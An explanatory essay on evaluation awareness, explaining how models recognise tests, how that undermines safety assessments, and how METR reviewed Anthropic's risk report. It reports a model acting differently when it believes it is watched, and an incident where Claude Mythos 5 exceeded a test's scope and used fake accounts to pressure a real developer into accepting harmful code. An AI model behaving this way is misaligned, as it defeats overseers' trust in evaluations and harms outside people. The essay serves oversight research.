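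In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell the two kinds apart. Gemini 2.5 Pro had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Both did better on transcripts of agents doing tasks than on chats.

An AUROC gives a lower bound on the $H$-divergence between tests and real conversations. Subtracting 0.5 from the AUROC gives the average gap, over all thresholds, between the share of tests that the model recognizes and the share of real conversations that it mistakes for tests. (The average gives equal weight to each rate of mistakes from 0 to 1.) For Gemini 2.5 Pro the average gap is 0.33, so the gap is at least that large at some threshold. The $H$-divergence between the two sets is therefore at least twice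 0.33, or 0.66, on a scale from 0 to 2.

Newer models appear more sensitive to the difference. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines the published safety assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2. In automated audits, an investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored how strongly awareness of a test had influenced the model. A score of 6 or more out of 10 meant the awareness was connected to a concrete choice or action. Mythos 5.2 scored that high in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

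These percentages come only from tests. To turn them into a distance, an evaluator would also need to know how often the model mistakes real work for a test. If that also happened in 43% of real conversations, the model's awareness would not separate tests from real conversations.

Recognition also matters only if it changes what the model does. cheema calls a model *evaluation invariant* if it behaves the same whether or not it believes it is in a test, and criticizes Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in either size or direction. A simple calculation shows why this estimate is important. Let $q$ be the share of tests that a model recognizes, $b$ its rate of misconduct in those tests and $a$ its rate in the others. The overall rate in testing is

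$$r=qb+(1-q)a.$$

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of test runs, but never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 43% of tests, then $a=0.01/0.57$, or about 1.8%, which is not much worse than the test result. If it recognizes 95%, $a$ is 20%. The same 1% result is therefore compatible with very different conduct in deployment, and the uncertainty grows quickly as the recognition rate approaches 100%.

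Even this calculation assumes that the tests a model doesn't recognize are otherwise like deployment. They may instead be the mildest tests, because strange, high-stakes scenarios are easier to identify as staged. Yet evaluators need those scenarios to learn how a model behaves far from its training. Training on them could make the problem worse by teaching the model to recognize staged scenarios.

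A recent incident shows how two explanations of good conduct can fit the same test results. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards against cyberattacks that Anthropic applies to its generally released models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organizations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer to accept harmful code.

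Anthropic and AISI both considered Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that the two organizations disagree about whether the reason is better training or greater awareness of being tested. A model that recognizes a test will act the same whether it learned "behave well" or "behave well when this is a test", just as, when the coin is at the wall, an agent will act the same whether it learned to get the coin or to run right. More tests of the same kind therefore can't settle the disagreement. Distinguishing the two goals requires observing the model in real use or in tests that it mistakes for real use.

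### How METR reviewed a claim about risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes claims that depend on this distance. It argues, in eight numbered claims, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low. One is that *unknown severe pervasive misalignment*, which would affect a model's conduct across many situations, is "very unlikely". Another is that the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in some situations, is low.

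Pervasive misalignment should show up in tests as well as in deployment, unless the model hides it, so even tests that are unlike deployment give evidence about it. But context-dependent misalignment may occur only in situations that the tests leave out, so to rule it out, an evaluator needs some idea of how well the tests cover the situations that arise in deployment.

Part of Anthropic's argument also rests on experience with earlier models. This is a separate generalization, from a reference set of earlier models to the new ones, and it needs evidence that the new models resemble the earlier ones in the respects that matter, including how readily they recognize tests.

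METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed this section of Anthropic's risk report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review relatively lightweight. They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact the review, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

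Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

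Basing the conclusion on a model's capabilities largely avoids the question of distance. If a model cannot cause a catastrophe, it doesn't matter much whether its good conduct in tests carries over to deployment. This argument weakens as models improve, and the conclusion then has to rely more on a claim about their goals.

METR had raised the problem earlier in the year about a previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) warns that evaluation awareness may have weakened Anthropic's alignment assessment. On its website, METR (2026) says its main disagreement with Anthropic is over the assessment's *sensitivity*, the probability of detecting misalignment if it exists.

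Suppose that before testing, a reviewer puts the probability of severe misalignment at 5%, and that the assessment never raises a false alarm. A clean result then lowers the probability to about 0.5% if the assessment's sensitivity is 90%, but only to about 3.6% if its sensitivity is 30%. Developers can estimate sensitivity by deliberately training misaligned models and checking whether the assessment detects them, but the estimate applies only to models that conceal their misalignment about as well as those did.

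METR's confidence in the earlier case rested partly on several weeks of public use without major incidents. Because that evidence comes from deployment itself, it doesn't depend on tests resembling real use. But it covers only the situations that came up in those weeks, and it misses any incidents that nobody noticed.

None of the eight claims in the August report states how far its tests are from deployment. The claims use words such as "unlikely" and "somewhat likely" to express confidence. The report lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes. The METR reviewers had only the document, so they could not run the models in both settings to measure the distance themselves.
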